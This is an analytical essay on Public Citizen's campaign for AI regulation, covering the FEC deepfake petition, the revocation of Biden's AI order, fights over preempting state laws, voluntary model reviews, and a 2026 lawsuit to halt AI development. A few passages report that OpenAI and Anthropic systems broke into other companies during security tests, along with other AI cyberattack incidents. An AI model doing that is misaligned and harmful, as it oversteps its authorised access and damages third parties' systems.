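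Public Citizen conceded in its October 2023 comment to the FEC that the rule would not cover outside groups, which buy many political ads. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, objected that officials had no workable way to decide whether an image such as the Fauci hug was meant to do damage, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). The institute also thought the difficulty of telling parody from misrepresentation would deter lawful speech. Public Citizen answered that its rule required intent to deceive and could leave room for parody.

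On 19 September 2024 the FEC declined to start a rulemaking and instead approved an interpretive rule by five votes to one. Under this nonbinding guidance, the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses, but the FEC left open whether a deepfake of an opponent breaks the law. Two of the three Democratic commissioners wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* that it gave "sought-after clarity" before the election. The third Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, voted against it. She argued that the FEC could have made a rule in time if it had moved faster, and could at least have settled how disclaimers would affect a case.

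When the FEC released a draft of the interpretive rule earlier that month, Weissman had said that it resolved "a question that was never in doubt". On the day of the vote, Gilbert called the FEC's wait-and-see approach "both spineless and shameful" in Public Citizen's *FEC Inaction Betrays its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable*. The group planned to ask the FEC to find violations as suitable cases arose.

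After sixteen months and two petitions, there was still no binding rule, so agency regulation could be much harder to obtain than an executive order. Cooksey's main reason for refusing was that Congress had not given the FEC the power to make such a rule, which strengthened the case for legislation but weakened Gilbert's claim that no new statute was needed. An agency whose existing law fit the problem better could act faster. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under existing telephone law, which makes robocalls that use them without prior consent illegal (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*, 2024).

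### Bills in Congress

Congress had many proposals for AI legislation. The AI Labeling Act, introduced by Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy in October 2023, would have required developers to put clear notices on AI-generated content. Weissman believed the order had already created that duty. Another bill would have set up a national commission to recommend AI regulation. The NO FAKES Act would have restricted unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness.

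The Congressional Research Service listed 12 bills on election deepfakes alone in the 2023–2024 Congress. The bipartisan Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have applied to anyone who knowingly distributed materially deceptive AI content to influence a federal election, including the outside groups that Public Citizen's petition could not cover. In May 2024, a Senate committee sent the full chamber a narrower bill that would have required disclaimers on certain AI-generated political ads. In September, Representatives Adam Schiff and Brian Fitzpatrick introduced another bill on AI in political ads. Schiff called it "the lowest hanging fruit there is", but both sponsors admitted it was a long shot, according to Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*.

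None of these bills became law before Trump took office. ARI had also helped lead a coalition of more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, that asked Congress to pass a law authorizing the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST. Lawmakers from both parties sponsored such bills, but in January 2025 the institute still depended on the Commerce Department's general powers, so the new administration could redirect it without asking Congress.

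## How Public Citizen responded to the revocation and to what followed

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which cancelled 78 of Biden's executive actions. In the preamble, he attacked diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, but gave no reason for including the AI order.

Trump gave his reasons for the revocation on 23 January in a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American "dominance" in AI. He gave OMB 60 days to revise its guidance on the government's own AI, and the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

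### What ended and what survived

Revoking an order cancels its instructions, but finished reports and guidance stay in place until someone withdraws them. On the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House counted more than 100 completed actions, so much of the work outlasted the order.

| Subject | Position on 20 January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the most capable models | Commerce had sent one survey and proposed a permanent rule | The duty lapsed with the order |
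| Safeguards for the government's own AI | OMB's guidance was in force | OMB issued new guidance in April 2025 |
| Labels on government content | NIST had published its overview, and OMB's advice was five months away | OMB no longer had to write the advice |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | The White House science office had published a framework | Trump told the office in May 2025 to revise or replace it |
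| Government testing of models | The AI Safety Institute had no law behind it | Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |

Even after the revocation, OMB's new guidance still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories, test "high-impact" systems before use and give people a way to appeal. But it dropped the separate instruction to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, which was close to the center of what Weissman had praised in 2023.

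Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, took a calmer view of the revocation than Public Citizen did and thought the order's work was already done. She was largely right about the many one-off tasks, such as reports and plans, but her point is weaker for ongoing requirements. The order's main requirement for private companies was that developers report on their models, and a report on last year's model is of little use for judging this year's.

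### The January 2025 statement

Weissman's response, in Public Citizen's *Trump Revokes Biden's EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, is four sentences long and much angrier than his 2023 statement. He began by saying that the "tech libertarian extremists" around Trump wanted to get rid of AI regulation "not to speed innovation but to boost profits".

He offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to test, since a company that releases products faster may both innovate more and earn more. The timing is some evidence against a simple exchange of money for policy, because the Republican platform promised the repeal in July 2024, months before technology companies paid for Trump's inauguration. The leading developers, which had the most to report, had also accepted mandatory reporting in principle, so they were not obviously desperate for the repeal. Still, investors and smaller firms may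 have wanted it more than OpenAI or Anthropic did, and Weissman was talking about the people around Trump rather than any particular laboratory.

The administration justified the revocation on grounds of innovation, and in a fact sheet on the 23 January order the White House accused Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle private companies and threaten American leadership. This is hard to reconcile with Biden's order, which required little of companies beyond reports. The administration had a better argument about what the order might lead to. Guidelines can become mandates, as Adam Thierer had warned in 2023, and a company planning a product two years ahead has to allow for that.

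Weissman responded to the innovation argument by saying that Biden's order had aimed to make AI "not just safer, but better", and that "smart regulation and public-minded investments" promote innovation. His claim about the order's aims is fair, because besides its safety provisions, the order supported researchers and young companies and told officials to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas. It is less clear how much these measures improved AI, since the programs were small and only 15 months old when the order was revoked.

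The statement did not explain his more general claim that regulation promotes innovation. Public Citizen offered an explanation in September 2025, when it told a Senate subcommittee that predictable, enforceable rules could build public trust. The idea is that people are more willing to buy a product if they believe someone has checked it, so regulation brings companies customers as well as costs. The group also cited company valuations, including more than $500 billion for OpenAI and $183 billion for Anthropic, as proof that regulation had not prevented growth. The valuations do show that existing state laws hadn't crippled the industry. But many of those laws dealt with narrow matters such as deepfake pornography, so the valuations are little evidence of how the strict testing regime the group wanted would affect growth.

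Weissman called the rollback "a giant handout" to Trump's new friends in technology, "paid for by the rest of us". No public money changed hands, so he presumably meant that companies would save on safety while the public bore the risk. "Giant" is hard to defend on the order's text, since developers escaped a reporting duty that one supporter had compared to sending a few emails. They probably benefited more from the signal that no stricter federal rules were on the way.

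The statement mentions none of the five features of the order that Weissman had praised in 2023, which concerned discrimination, labeling, testing, monopolies and weapons, so a reader would not learn what the country had lost. It also leaves out the call for agency regulation and legislation, although the revocation had just shown why an executive order could not replace them. Weissman treated the repeal of the order as the elimination of AI regulation, which blurred the distinction he had drawn 15 months earlier between the order and regulation.

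### The action plan and the states

After the revocation, the main dispute shifted to state AI laws. State legislatures had passed such laws while Congress had not, and technology companies wanted Congress to block them. In June 2025, Republican senators tried to do so by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill. When Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz cut it to five years and added exceptions for laws protecting children, artists and workers, Public Citizen's Big Tech accountability advocate, J.B. Branch, replied in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing." At the start of July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

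The administration published its AI Action Plan later that month. Public Citizen attacked it in a release, *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, for speeding up permits for data centers, loosening oversight of the AI that agencies buy, and making federal money conditional on states dropping their consumer protections. The group also wrongly wrote that the plan "revokes the Biden-era AI Executive Order", which Trump had revoked six months earlier, as the group's own January statement records. Lisa Gilbert, by then co-president with Weissman, added to the confusion by discussing "the EO", apparently one of the executive orders Trump signed alongside the plan.

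Some of the July arguments were new. Branch warned that households would pay higher electricity bills to subsidize power for data centers, and objected that an antisemitic chatbot run by Elon Musk was receiving millions in federal contracts. Weissman had hoped in 2023 that the government would raise standards through its purchases, but Branch now saw it rewarding a bad product. Weissman repeated that regulation "facilitates innovation". *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, by Beller, Branch and colleagues at Public Citizen, added the product-safety principle behind most of the group's AI work, that companies should have to prove a system safe before it reaches the public. Branch also said "We need rules and accountability" on behalf of a coalition whose joint statement the AI Now Institute helped publish.

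Public Citizen set out its position most fully in its September statement to the Senate, which urged that "Congress—not the Executive alone" set durable rules and warned that the country would otherwise go through "policy whiplash" and litigation. Weissman had not made this argument about revocation in either 2023 or January 2025, and by September there was an example to support it. The group was also more careful about the action plan than it had been in July, writing that the plan "suggests" the government could withhold funding from states with burdensome AI laws.

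Public Citizen's demands included independent audits of high-risk systems, safety testing of AI companions before release, and mandatory labels and watermarks on AI-generated content. Weissman had credited Biden's order with requiring labels and tests. Two years later, Public Citizen asked Congress to create those requirements, without indicating that they had existed before.

The group also asked Congress for a "federal floor". The preemption dispute centers on whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws. Suppose Congress required companies to test AI companions once a year. California could still require a test every three months if the law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Companies have an interest in a ceiling because it would give them one rule to follow across the country, and complying with 50 different laws is expensive, especially for small firms.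 Public Citizen replied that there was no federal rule to replace the state laws. In its statement, it listed Tennessee's ban on cloning artists' voices without consent, laws in Utah and Nevada on AI mental health tools, and deepfake election laws in half the states. Preemption without a federal rule would remove these laws without replacing them.

### A president's power over state law

Trump tried to act against state AI laws by executive order, without Congress. When news of the order leaked in November 2025, Public Citizen called it "almost unfathomable" to block state regulation with "no meaningful federal standards in place". Branch was still pressing Congress for safeguards on 10 December, when he testified on AI in finance to the House Committee on Financial Services (Branch (2025), in *From Principles to Policy*). Trump signed the order the next day. California had the most to lose,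 having enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

In Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies' Christmas Wish*, Weissman called Trump's executive order "mostly bluster." He argued that a president alone cannot preempt state law, told states to keep regulating, and expected the order to lose in court. He was right on the central legal point. Federal law overrides state law, but an executive order does so only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. That limit, which had also made Biden's order weak against companies, protected the states here because Congress had just refused to block state AI laws.

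But "bluster" understates the powers a president does have. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome of those laws. He also threatened some of the states' broadband funding. A small state may drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of a grant, even if the state would have won in court.

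Weissman also returned to Trump's motive, saying that large technology companies had spent at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle. This is much stronger evidence than he had given in January. It shows that the companies bought access and wanted preemption, but not that Trump would have decided differently without the money.

The White House sent Congress a "legislative framework" for AI on 20 March 2026 (MLex, *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*, 2026). Under the framework, a national AI policy would override state laws, which the December order could not do. In Public Citizen's *Trump Releases 'Disgraceful' AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*, Weissman called it a "hollow document" with one serious provision, the preemption of all state AI laws. He said preemption would leave the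 United States with no AI regulation except rules on nonconsensual intimate deepfakes.

Weissman's claim goes too far if "regulation" includes general consumer and civil rights laws, which also apply to AI, but it is close to the truth for laws written specifically about AI. He also conceded that the states "aren't keeping up" with the risks, so he was defending their laws as the best available rather than as adequate.

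He predicted that the framework would be "dead on arrival in Congress", but lawmakers still pursued preemption. On 4 June, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Public Citizen joined more than 130 groups in a letter, organized by Demand Progress, asking congressional leaders to reject the bill. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), another signatory, quoted what appears to be the same letter. Its signatories said they were "not against a national approach to AI" and would accept a strong federal floor, but they objected to even a temporary ceiling during "the most consequential years this technology will ever have".

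### Voluntary reviews and demands for binding rules

Trump moved partway back toward federal oversight on 2 June 2026 with an order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. Agencies were to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the administration had considered mandatory reviews and dropped them. Trump had postponed the signing in May because he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

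PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, described this as "a full circle", which is only partly right. Biden required developers to report the results of any tests they had run but gave officials no access to the models. Trump offered officials early access to the models, but only if a company agreed.

Roll Call quoted two advocacy groups that wanted Congress to make the reviews mandatory. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI said that voluntary reviews were not enough. ARI's president called the order's policies "positive steps forward" before asking for legislation, much as Weissman had responded to Biden in 2023. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had a bill to make reviews compulsory. Two months later, Common Dreams reported that the voluntary scheme still lacked details. OpenAI and Anthropic had just revealed that their systems had broken into other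 companies during security tests.

Public Citizen responded to those incidents in August. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had published a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks. They asked governments to fund cyber defense and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. Branch, now the group's director of federal AI governance and technology policy, replied in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* that if the threat was serious enough to require government action, it also required "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability" for the companies causing it.

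Branch's consistency argument is good against any company that lobbies against safety rules while asking for public money, but it doesn't make the companies' request wrong. Hospitals would need better defenses even if Congress regulated every American developer, because attackers could use models from other countries. In September, after OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, Public Citizen's *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation* went further and called for investigations.

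On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open whether the steps might later become law. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) covered the criticism that followed. A year earlier, Public Citizen had told senators that the time for "voluntary guidelines and industry self-regulation is over".

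### From Congress to court

Congress had still not passed a general AI law by mid-November 2026. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in September that regulation might not come quickly. The Democrats then won control of Congress in the midterm elections, with some promising to regulate the industry.

On 12 November, Public Citizen joined the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models. The headline of Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced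 AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks. Weissman had asked Congress for a moratorium on deployment in May 2023, whereas the lawsuit asks a court to halt development as well.

The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also cite past cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could someday destroy humanity.

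To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. This argument is plausible, because the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organization's diversion of staff time can count as such a loss. Winning the order they want will be much harder, because a judge would have to find that developing new models is itself unlawful or unfair, when neither Congress nor California has banned it. The judge would also have to decide what counts as a "new" model and when the halt should end, which Weissman's 2023 proposal also left open.
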